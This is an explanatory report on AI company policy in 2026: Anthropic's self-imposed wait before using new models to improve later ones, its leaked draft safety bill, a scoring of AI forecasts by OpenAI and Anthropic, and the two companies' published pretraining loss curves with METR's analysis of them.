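The second essay, of 30 November, made commitments that affected speed more directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and might lengthen the wait over time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that the essay also announced the delay to the start of pretraining, from November to January.

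The cost of the 14-day wait depends on how much better each new model is than the last, because staff can still use the old one. If research goes k times as fast with the new model, the wait delays it by:

14 × (1 − 1/k) days

Under the rule, a model that makes research 10% faster than its predecessor did would delay Anthropic by only 1.3 days, but one that makes research twice as fast would delay it by a week. The rule therefore slows ordinary progress only slightly, but it would have a larger effect if AI begins to improve itself in large steps.

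News reports differed on the other measure. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), published by CNN, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, whereas *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay to training. The difference matters because delaying training slows the company's own progress, while pausing releases could widen the gap between its internal models and those available to the public.

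### The bet behind Anthropic

Amodei also explained in the second essay the bet he and his colleagues made in founding Anthropic. They believed that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that a careful company could improve its rivals' choices as well as its own. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices if they want to hire the same people.

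As an example of how this works, Amodei wrote that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledged that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

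The bet succeeds only if Anthropic's good influence on other companies outweighs the harm of speeding them up. Amodei offered his own experience and Anthropic's record as evidence. Some public evidence also supports his view. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published policies for handling dangerous capabilities within nine months after Anthropic published its own in September 2023. But governments were asking companies for such policies at the time, so it is unclear how much Anthropic influenced them. To judge the bet, an outsider would also need an estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, which Amodei didn't give.

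Karpf objected to the first essay mainly because he thought the industry shouldn't design its own regulation. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine them heavily. He predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

### The leaked draft bill

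A month later, on 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The report gave readers a chance to compare the company's lobbying with its public position.

The draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, described how difficult it would be to use that power. Several provisions differed from what Anthropic had said in public, including in Amodei's June essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", which *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping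 AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarised:

| | Public position | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | The government should be able to block unsafe releases | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court |
| Outside evaluators | They should have access similar to employees' | They could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them |
| Speed of progress | Companies should agree limits on unchecked progress | No such limits |
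| State laws | Congress should override them only with a very strong federal standard | Congress would override state laws on frontier AI |

Critics focused on the power to block a model. Under the draft, the court wouldn't have to defer to the Commerce Department or to evaluators, but it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

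Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, although he preferred the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. He thought it indefensible that the Commerce Department couldn't strengthen the draft's standards as AI improved. One of Anthropic's own co-founders had recently said that AI might achieve full recursive self-improvement the following year.

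Anthropic's explanation changed after the criticism. A spokesperson had first told Politico that the draft set out proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, later said that the draft translated those proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. Staff were still working out whether the ideas in Amodei's September essay could be turned into law. Cimino defended the court's role as a protection against abuse, but promised to revise the section on state laws.

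Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agreed that nobody circulates a bill containing everything they want. But he took the draft as evidence of what Anthropic would accept, and considered that far too little. He thought the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

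After Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but now had to be judged by their actions, Amodei gave his own account on 7 December. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026), Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that it wasn't a complete bill, or even a first draft of one. He took responsibility for two mistakes: letting staff package the text so that it looked like a finished bill, and the overly broad wording of the section on state laws. He said he hadn't read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law.

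This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Congress should act on the policies. It could explain why the draft lacked Amodei's newest ideas, since staff had only a few weeks to work on them. It explains the limits on blocking models less well, because someone at Anthropic had to choose them and Cimino later defended the reasoning behind them. The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model that year, so the company had an obvious motive to want a court to restrain officials. That motive could be reasonable, but Anthropic's public essays had given readers little reason to expect it to matter so much.

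Amodei also described lobbying that supports his account. He said that in 2024 he personally drafted several alternative versions of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and phoned the governor about it. He said Anthropic had since pressed for laws stronger than California's SB 53 in several other states. 华尔街见闻 reported that his post received almost 1.9 million views, and that many replies attacked him for helping write the laws that would govern his own company.

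## How have organisations' published forecasts turned out?

Several forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 have now come due, but some of the companies' forecasts are too vague to check. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki told journalists to expect "pretty significant improvements in the short term" and "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". He didn't say when the short term would end or what would count as significant.

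A usable forecast needs a date, a probability, a test that people who disagree about AI would apply in the same way, and a record of revisions. Without the record, someone who changes their mind the week before an event can look as accurate as someone who predicted it two years earlier.

Words such as "could" make a forecast hard to judge, even if it has a date. In November 2026, OpenAI said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. Almost any outcome would be compatible with that statement.

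### Scoring a set of forecasts

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. For a set of N forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes o (1 or 0), it is the average of the squared errors:

Brier score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose an imaginary company made three forecasts:

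| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our next model will pass a medical exam by June | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A rival will release a stronger model by September | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| AI will write 90% of our code by December | 95% | No | 0.90 |

The average is 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 the company would have scored by saying 50% every time. The confident mistake on the third forecast accounts for more than two thirds of the total. If the company had said 70% instead, its average would have been 0.30.

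Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, but 0.27 if they exaggerate to 95% (lower is better).

### The companies' forecasts

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy when it thought "powerful AI" might arrive, and worded the forecast differently in a summary on its website. That same month, Amodei made several predictions at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI announced its research goals in an October 2025 livestream, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* and TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quote. In November, OpenAI published its forecasts about science in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025).

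Amodei made a newer forecast at Davos in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic published another in *When AI builds itself* in mid-2026.

| Who and when | Wording | Test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Four listed abilities | Open |
| Anthropic's website, March 2025 | Powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | The same four abilities | Open, due within months |
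| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel winners in "two years, three years, maybe four years", with 70–80% confidence | None | Open until March 2029 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In "three to six months", AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | None | Missed on the most natural readings |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" | None | Not reached by May 2026 on Anthropic's count, though "may" allowed for that |
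| OpenAI, October 2025 | "We think it is plausible" to have an automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI's own measurements | OpenAI announced success on 6 September 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher" | Altman said OpenAI would define it | Open; OpenAI reports strong progress |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | None | Happened, and AI did far more |
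| OpenAI, November 2025 | "In 2028 and beyond", systems that can make "more significant discoveries" ("pretty confident") | None | Happened in 2026 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may handle most software engineering in six to twelve months | None | Due by January 2027 |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Claude's code will be "strictly better within the year" than code by Anthropic's staff | None | Open |

Only one of the eleven forecasts has a numerical probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for either company without guessing what probabilities its words meant.

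### AI-written code

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He thought AI was writing around 90% of the merged code (the code a team accepts into its shared files) on a minority of teams, but about 50% across the company. Counting every useful script, including those run once and thrown away, might have brought the share close to 90%, but he thought most people would not have understood the prediction that way.

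Amodei gave no probability, so Greenblatt had to infer one to score the prediction. He took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65% chance within six, which would score 0.42. He estimated that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one "bit", meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did.

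Later figures conflict. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But Anthropic said only that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged as of May when it published an official count. The Decoder's article about the count gave the share as above 90% in its headline but 80% in its text. Cherny may have been using a broader definition or speaking loosely. The official count supports Greenblatt's earlier warning to trust precise written figures over executives' offhand remarks.

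If Amodei meant the whole industry, he was further off. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Developers surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated an average of 42% for 2025. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reported that AI agents started just over 40% of proposed code changes on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These figures measure different things, and nobody has measured the whole industry's share, but none is near 90%.

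However, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025. Someone who planned for 90% by September would have been many months too early, but by the following spring they would have been much closer to the truth than someone who had dismissed the prediction and planned for 10%.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of productivity. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. He asked Anthropic to forecast more meaningful outcomes over the next three to twelve months, such as which engineering tasks AI will complete alone.

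### Powerful AI by 2027

Anthropic told the White House the earliest time that powerful AI might plausibly arrive, but its website gave the time it expected powerful AI to arrive. In the same month, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, estimated two to four years, a range that extended to 2029. Officials who read only the website would have planned for a date up to two years earlier than officials who heard only Amodei.

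Anthropic gave a test for powerful AI. The system would have to match Nobel winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to someone doing digital work, reason independently through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Outsiders could check most of this, although they might disagree about how many disciplines are enough.

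By late 2026 the evidence was strongest in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. The proof goes well beyond what the test requires in mathematics, but it doesn't show whether AI meets the test in biology or engineering. In mid-2026, Anthropic projected that in 2027 AI could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks, which fits the later part of its forecast better than late 2026.

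Greenblatt worried in 2025 that if powerful AI was going to be late, Anthropic would admit it only after the deadline, instead of revising its forecast during 2026. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what had surprised him over the previous three years, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is too wide for judging this forecast, because with two extra years, powerful AI could arrive in early 2029 and Anthropic could still say the forecast on its website was right.

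### Scientific discovery

OpenAI's forecasts about science were wrong in the other direction. In August 2026 the company announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten major open problems in mathematics, using about $2,000 worth of computation (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In October it published results on 372 more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of these and had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs, and nobody had yet confirmed that the problem statements in the computer-checked proofs matched the original problems. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found no precedent in the history of science.

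OpenAI expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Strictly speaking, it was right about 2026, because a system that can prove major theorems can also make small discoveries. The 2026 forecast would have scored almost perfectly if OpenAI had given it a 95% probability. But a university that relied on it to plan a mathematics department would have been badly misled. A forecast that AI will reach *at least* some level doesn't show how far beyond that level it might go, so an organisation also needs to say how likely it thinks a much bigger advance is.

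The Decoder reported that Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, predicted that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering. He gave no test for this prediction, so he might have judged it correct even after a disappointing year.

This underestimate is evidence against the claim that AI companies always exaggerate. It may also reflect embarrassment, since OpenAI executives recently had to delete posts falsely claiming that GPT-5 had solved previously unsolved mathematics problems.

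### Forecasters who publish probabilities and revisions

The AI Futures Project comes much closer to the standard than the companies. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress was very roughly 65% as fast as they had predicted. The group had already moved its dates later during 2025. In 2026 it moved them earlier again, and by November that year it expected fully automated AI research in 2027, as in the original scenario.

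The forecasters gave reasons for each published revision, and the reversal is evidence that they weren't simply defending their first answer. A critic could still say that they learned little, since they ended up where they started. Nobody can score the most important forecasts yet, because the milestones haven't been reached or missed.

Revisions also affect how to score a forecast. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance for 300 days, raises this to 90% for the last 65 days of the year, and the event happens on the final day. The squared error of their last forecast is 0.01, but their daily average over the year is 0.53. Forecasting tournaments often use the daily average for this reason, and outsiders can calculate it only if the forecaster keeps a record of every change.

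Expert panels usually publish probabilities and clear tests, but this has not made their AI forecasts accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked superforecasters and AI experts whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, giving the forecasts Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

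Forecasts from large surveys can also change quickly. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In a survey of 2,778 researchers a year later, that date was 2047.

Company leaders have often been more accurate than the people whose forecasts are easiest to score, as Todd also found. This is a reason to want company forecasts that are just as easy to score, since insiders know more but have published almost nothing that outsiders can check against results.

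### What a wager adds

Someone who risks an amount a to win an amount b gains on average only if their chance of winning is above a/(a + b). A bet therefore shows roughly how confident each side is, and gives both a financial reason not to exaggerate. The two sides also have to agree in advance on what counts as winning, which can expose differences they would miss in a general argument.

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and in 1978 he won. More recent bets have mostly gone in AI's favour. In 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader that an image generator would be able to draw most of five complicated scenes correctly by June 2025. The test they had agreed on proved inadequate. Alexander declared victory after three months, but withdrew the claim when readers disputed how he had judged the pictures. He won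 in 2025 with a newer model.

In 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded a bet on the same mathematics olympiad result that the panel had considered. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, and they staked reputation rather than money. Yudkowsky won, but winning a bet shows only that someone was less wrong than their opponent. At those figures, his Brier score would be 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, where 0 is a perfect forecast.

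Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, have a bet that runs until the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, although people may be less careful with a donation than with a bet they could profit from.

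Company leaders rarely accept offers to bet on their forecasts. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Gary Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and Musk didn't accept. Musk could easily afford to lose the money, but losing would embarrass him publicly, and winning would add little to what he already gains if his company succeeds.

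Companies are also awkward to bet against because they have private information and can influence the result, for instance by releasing a model early. A sensible outsider would therefore demand very favourable odds. A company preparing to sell shares would have to ask its lawyers whether the bet disclosed something investors should have heard first.

Companies stake far larger sums when they buy computing power. Patel asked Amodei why, if AGI was imminent, Anthropic didn't buy more of this computing power. Such spending is a costly signal, but it is hard to interpret. A data centre can pay for itself by serving today's customers, so buying one doesn't commit a company to a particular date for AGI. Difficulty borrowing or a shortage of chips might also limit how much a completely confident company buys.

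### Goals are not forecasts

Altman said OpenAI thought the research intern was "plausible" by September 2026 and called it an internal goal. The Information reported it as Pachocki's "very specific prediction". The difference matters because a company can sensibly set a goal that it has only a 30% chance of reaching, but if it forecasts success, readers will assume it thinks success is likely.

Altman said that OpenAI might totally fail to meet its goals, but that the public had an interest in knowing about them because of their potential impact. That is an even better reason to publish the chance of meeting them. Central banks do something similar. The Bank of England has a 2% inflation target and separately publishes a forecast, which often differs from the target. If OpenAI said it had a 40% chance of building an automated researcher by March 2028, governments could plan for both possibilities.

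OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. But a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the claim, since an intern also needs help. But whether OpenAI reached the goal depends on how much help is allowed, and it had not set a limit when it announced the goal.

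OpenAI has accepted an outside judge in another setting. On the day of the livestream, it announced an agreement with Microsoft under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft had money at stake and, unlike the public, could insist on this.

Publishing a goal can make success more likely. Managers may give the project more staff and computing power to avoid a public failure, and people who want to work on it know where to apply. Chipmakers used Gordon Moore's forecast about the number of transistors on a chip as a shared schedule, which helped keep it true for decades. Psychologists have found that specific, difficult goals usually improve performance, but some experiments suggest that people work less hard after others have acknowledged their intentions. Neither finding is strong evidence about how a company with thousands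 of employees would behave.

A public deadline also encourages a company to choose an easier definition of its goal. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of having an AI that can complete research tasks unaided by the deadline, and an 85% chance of having one that needs regular help. If it can decide afterwards which of these it meant, it will announce success 85% of the time. Outsiders can't tell how much of that success came from hard work and how much from the choice of definition.

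Published deadlines can also be dangerous because they can discourage a company from pausing for safety. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop development if the risk becomes unacceptable. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. A longer pause could make it miss its March 2028 goal, and its leaders would then have to explain a public failure as well as a safety problem. They could reduce this pressure by stating now which safety results the goal depends on.

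### How much the record can show

A few results can't show whether a forecaster is reliable. Suppose an organisation makes five forecasts at 80%, but events of the kind it predicts happen only 60% of the time. At least four of the five forecasts will still come true about a third of the time, which would make the organisation look well calibrated.

The companies' forecasts are also correlated. Most of them depend on how fast AI advances, so one unexpectedly fast year makes many optimistic forecasts come true together. Eleven such forecasts provide much less evidence than eleven independent ones would.

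Leaders also choose what to predict, and give so many interviews that reporters can usually find both a remark that proved right and one that proved wrong. Greenblatt recognised that criticism like his might discourage specific predictions, and promised to make a special effort to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term ones.

With those limits, the results so far suggest that readers should take the direction of a company's forecast seriously but allow for the timing to be off by at least a year either way. AI-written code arrived later than Amodei predicted, while major mathematical discoveries came more than a year before OpenAI expected them. These results are not a fair basis for ranking the two companies, because Anthropic's prediction was more precise and so more likely to turn out wrong.

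## What did the companies reveal when they published their pretraining loss?

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own figures on 4 December. These figures were much more exact than the companies' forecasts, which gave outsiders little to check. The two companies also disagreed in public about whether loss is a good basis for deciding when to slow down.

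### Loss and perplexity

Loss averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that came next. Perplexity puts the same result on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model has read "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then gives "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.05. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities (2.30, 0.92 and 3.00), which is 2.07, and the perplexity is 7.9. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.1, the loss falls to 1.84 and the perplexity to 6.3.

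A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a program can use short codes for the words the model rates as likely. Pachocki thinks most AI techniques just harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. He therefore considers progress in compression the key to understanding progress in AI.

### Why companies had guarded these figures

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. It therefore shows how good a company's data, model design and training methods are in pretraining. A rival that sees a sudden fall in loss learns that a better method exists. If it also knows how much computing power the company used, it can estimate how efficient the method is.

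Developers also use loss to predict how a much larger model will perform. They train small models, measure their loss and extend the trend. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 included a chart of this kind, which showed that the method worked. But the chart gave computing power only as a fraction of what GPT-4 had used, so readers could not tell how much that was.

OpenAI had long relied on the kind of test it used for the new figures. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion between OpenAI staff, quotes one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code. OpenAI keeps this code private, so a model can't do well by having memorised it from the internet, but outsiders can't repeat the test either.

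### OpenAI's curve and its proposal

OpenAI's curve begins with GPT-3.5 and is nearly flat for years. Mowshowitz noted little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to 机器之心. These losses mean that GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, Astra about 47% and the unreleased model about 48%.

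OpenAI's models became far more useful between 2023 and late 2025, even though their pretraining loss stayed mostly flat. Mowshowitz concluded that almost all of this progress came from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason before answering. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876. GPT-5.5 later scored about the same, so some of the fall in loss in 2026 only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a bigger model.

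Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal, even though they helped competitors. He wanted developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

According to 机器之心's summary, he favoured using loss because it captures a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike a benchmark, remains informative once models get nearly every question right. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before they begin RL, which may carry risks of its own.

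Pachocki also listed four difficulties: companies' figures are hard to compare, a loss value doesn't correspond to any particular danger, loss doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

OpenAI's suggestion that AI might bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027 would be easier to judge if it were stated as a forecast of loss. If released models improved on Astra at the average rate of OpenAI's models before 2026, their loss would reach about 0.736 by the end of 2027. At the rate METR estimated for 2026, it would reach about 0.585. OpenAI's unreleased model already had a loss below 0.736 in November 2026.

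### METR's fit

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham published METR's analysis. They plotted loss against release date, leaving out the unreleased model, and fitted a two-segment line. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

Such a large change is surprising because each equal reduction in loss usually takes several times as much computing power as the last, unless researchers find better methods or data.

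The figure of 7.1 depends on how METR fitted the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that METR's range was about four to ten times. Few of the 13 models came out after the break, so one unusually good or bad model can change the slope considerably, but even a fourfold increase would be large.

Leaving out the unreleased model was reasonable because it had no release date to plot. Its loss was 0.029 below Astra's, which is about two months of progress at the new rate or 16 months at the old one.

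### Did progress really speed up?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI found better ways to pretrain models, perhaps with help from AI. METR had just concluded from a study inside Anthropic that progress there was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But OpenAI's curve shows only that loss fell faster, not how much AI contributed.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI solved its problems, it could apply all those ideas together and use computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. gw thought that five or six months was enough time to get from Spud to GPT-6.2 in this way. gw didn't claim this was definitely what happened,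 but criticised METR for leaving it out, since ordinary human research could explain most of the jump.

According to gw, pretraining did speed up, but mainly because OpenAI was catching up. If OpenAI is working through a backlog of old ideas, the fall in its loss should slow once they run out, whereas if AI is steadily producing new ideas, the fall should continue. The unreleased model shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but a backlog could easily last for one more model. OpenAI's next few loss figures would therefore be much more informative than another analysis of the first 13.

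The measurement could also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small, which makes each figure less precise. But every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually hard file would raise the loss for all of them, and chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large and steady fall.

A bias towards newer models is more plausible. If OpenAI trained its recent models on much more code, or on code more like its own, they would predict the test set better without improving as much elsewhere. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, wouldn't use loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different data, and used benchmarks instead. They trained small models, combining training methods and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that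 better data had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Better data is real progress, but loss on one company's code doesn't show whether a dataset is better in general or merely contains more code.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of code wasn't decisive. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) measured the loss of models that anyone can download on recent code, web pages and other material. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and his main conclusion hardly changed with the choice of text. He couldn't test OpenAI's models, whose training data may have changed more.

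Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reported a concern that the figures might not correct for this. Suppose a model gives a line of code a probability of one in 1,000. If the tokenizer splits the line into ten tokens, the loss per token is 0.69. If a new tokenizer splits it into eight, the loss per token is 0.86, although the model predicts the line as well as before.

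A change like this could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early part of the curve look too flat and the later fall look sharper. But it happened in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

It is harder to explain why, according to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. A model could therefore do much better on benchmarks with little change in loss. OpenAI may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and relied more on pretraining afterwards, in which case overall capability would have risen more evenly than either pretraining or the use of output did.

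METR published this as a preliminary note, with less review than its research reports. It fits Mowshowitz's account of the flat years, and it implies that a sevenfold change in loss isn't necessarily a sevenfold change in AI progress.

### Anthropic's curve

In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind", and published Anthropic's losses since Claude 1:

| Model | Date | Loss |
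|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 (best public model in early December) | 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) explained in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Even a mediocre model gets a low loss on text full of repeated phrases, and loss per character is lower than loss per token. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't mean that it predicts text three times as well as Astra, whose loss was 0.761.

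METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, over nearly the same period. The losses were measured on different texts, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but their similarity gives some support to gw's view that OpenAI was catching up with improvements it might otherwise have made earlier.

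Anthropic's acceleration also depends on the internal models. Between February 2025 and April 2026, its best public loss fell by about 0.025 a year. From April to November, its best loss fell by about 0.022 a year counting only public models, but by about 0.043 a year including the internal ones. Someone who saw only the public models' losses would have had no reason to think that Anthropic's pretraining had sped up. These rates depend heavily on a few dates, so they are a much weaker result than METR's fit for OpenAI.

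### Would a limit on loss work?

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor limit. His main objection is that it misses the effects of RL, and he used OpenAI's own models to show this. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

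A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's three Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

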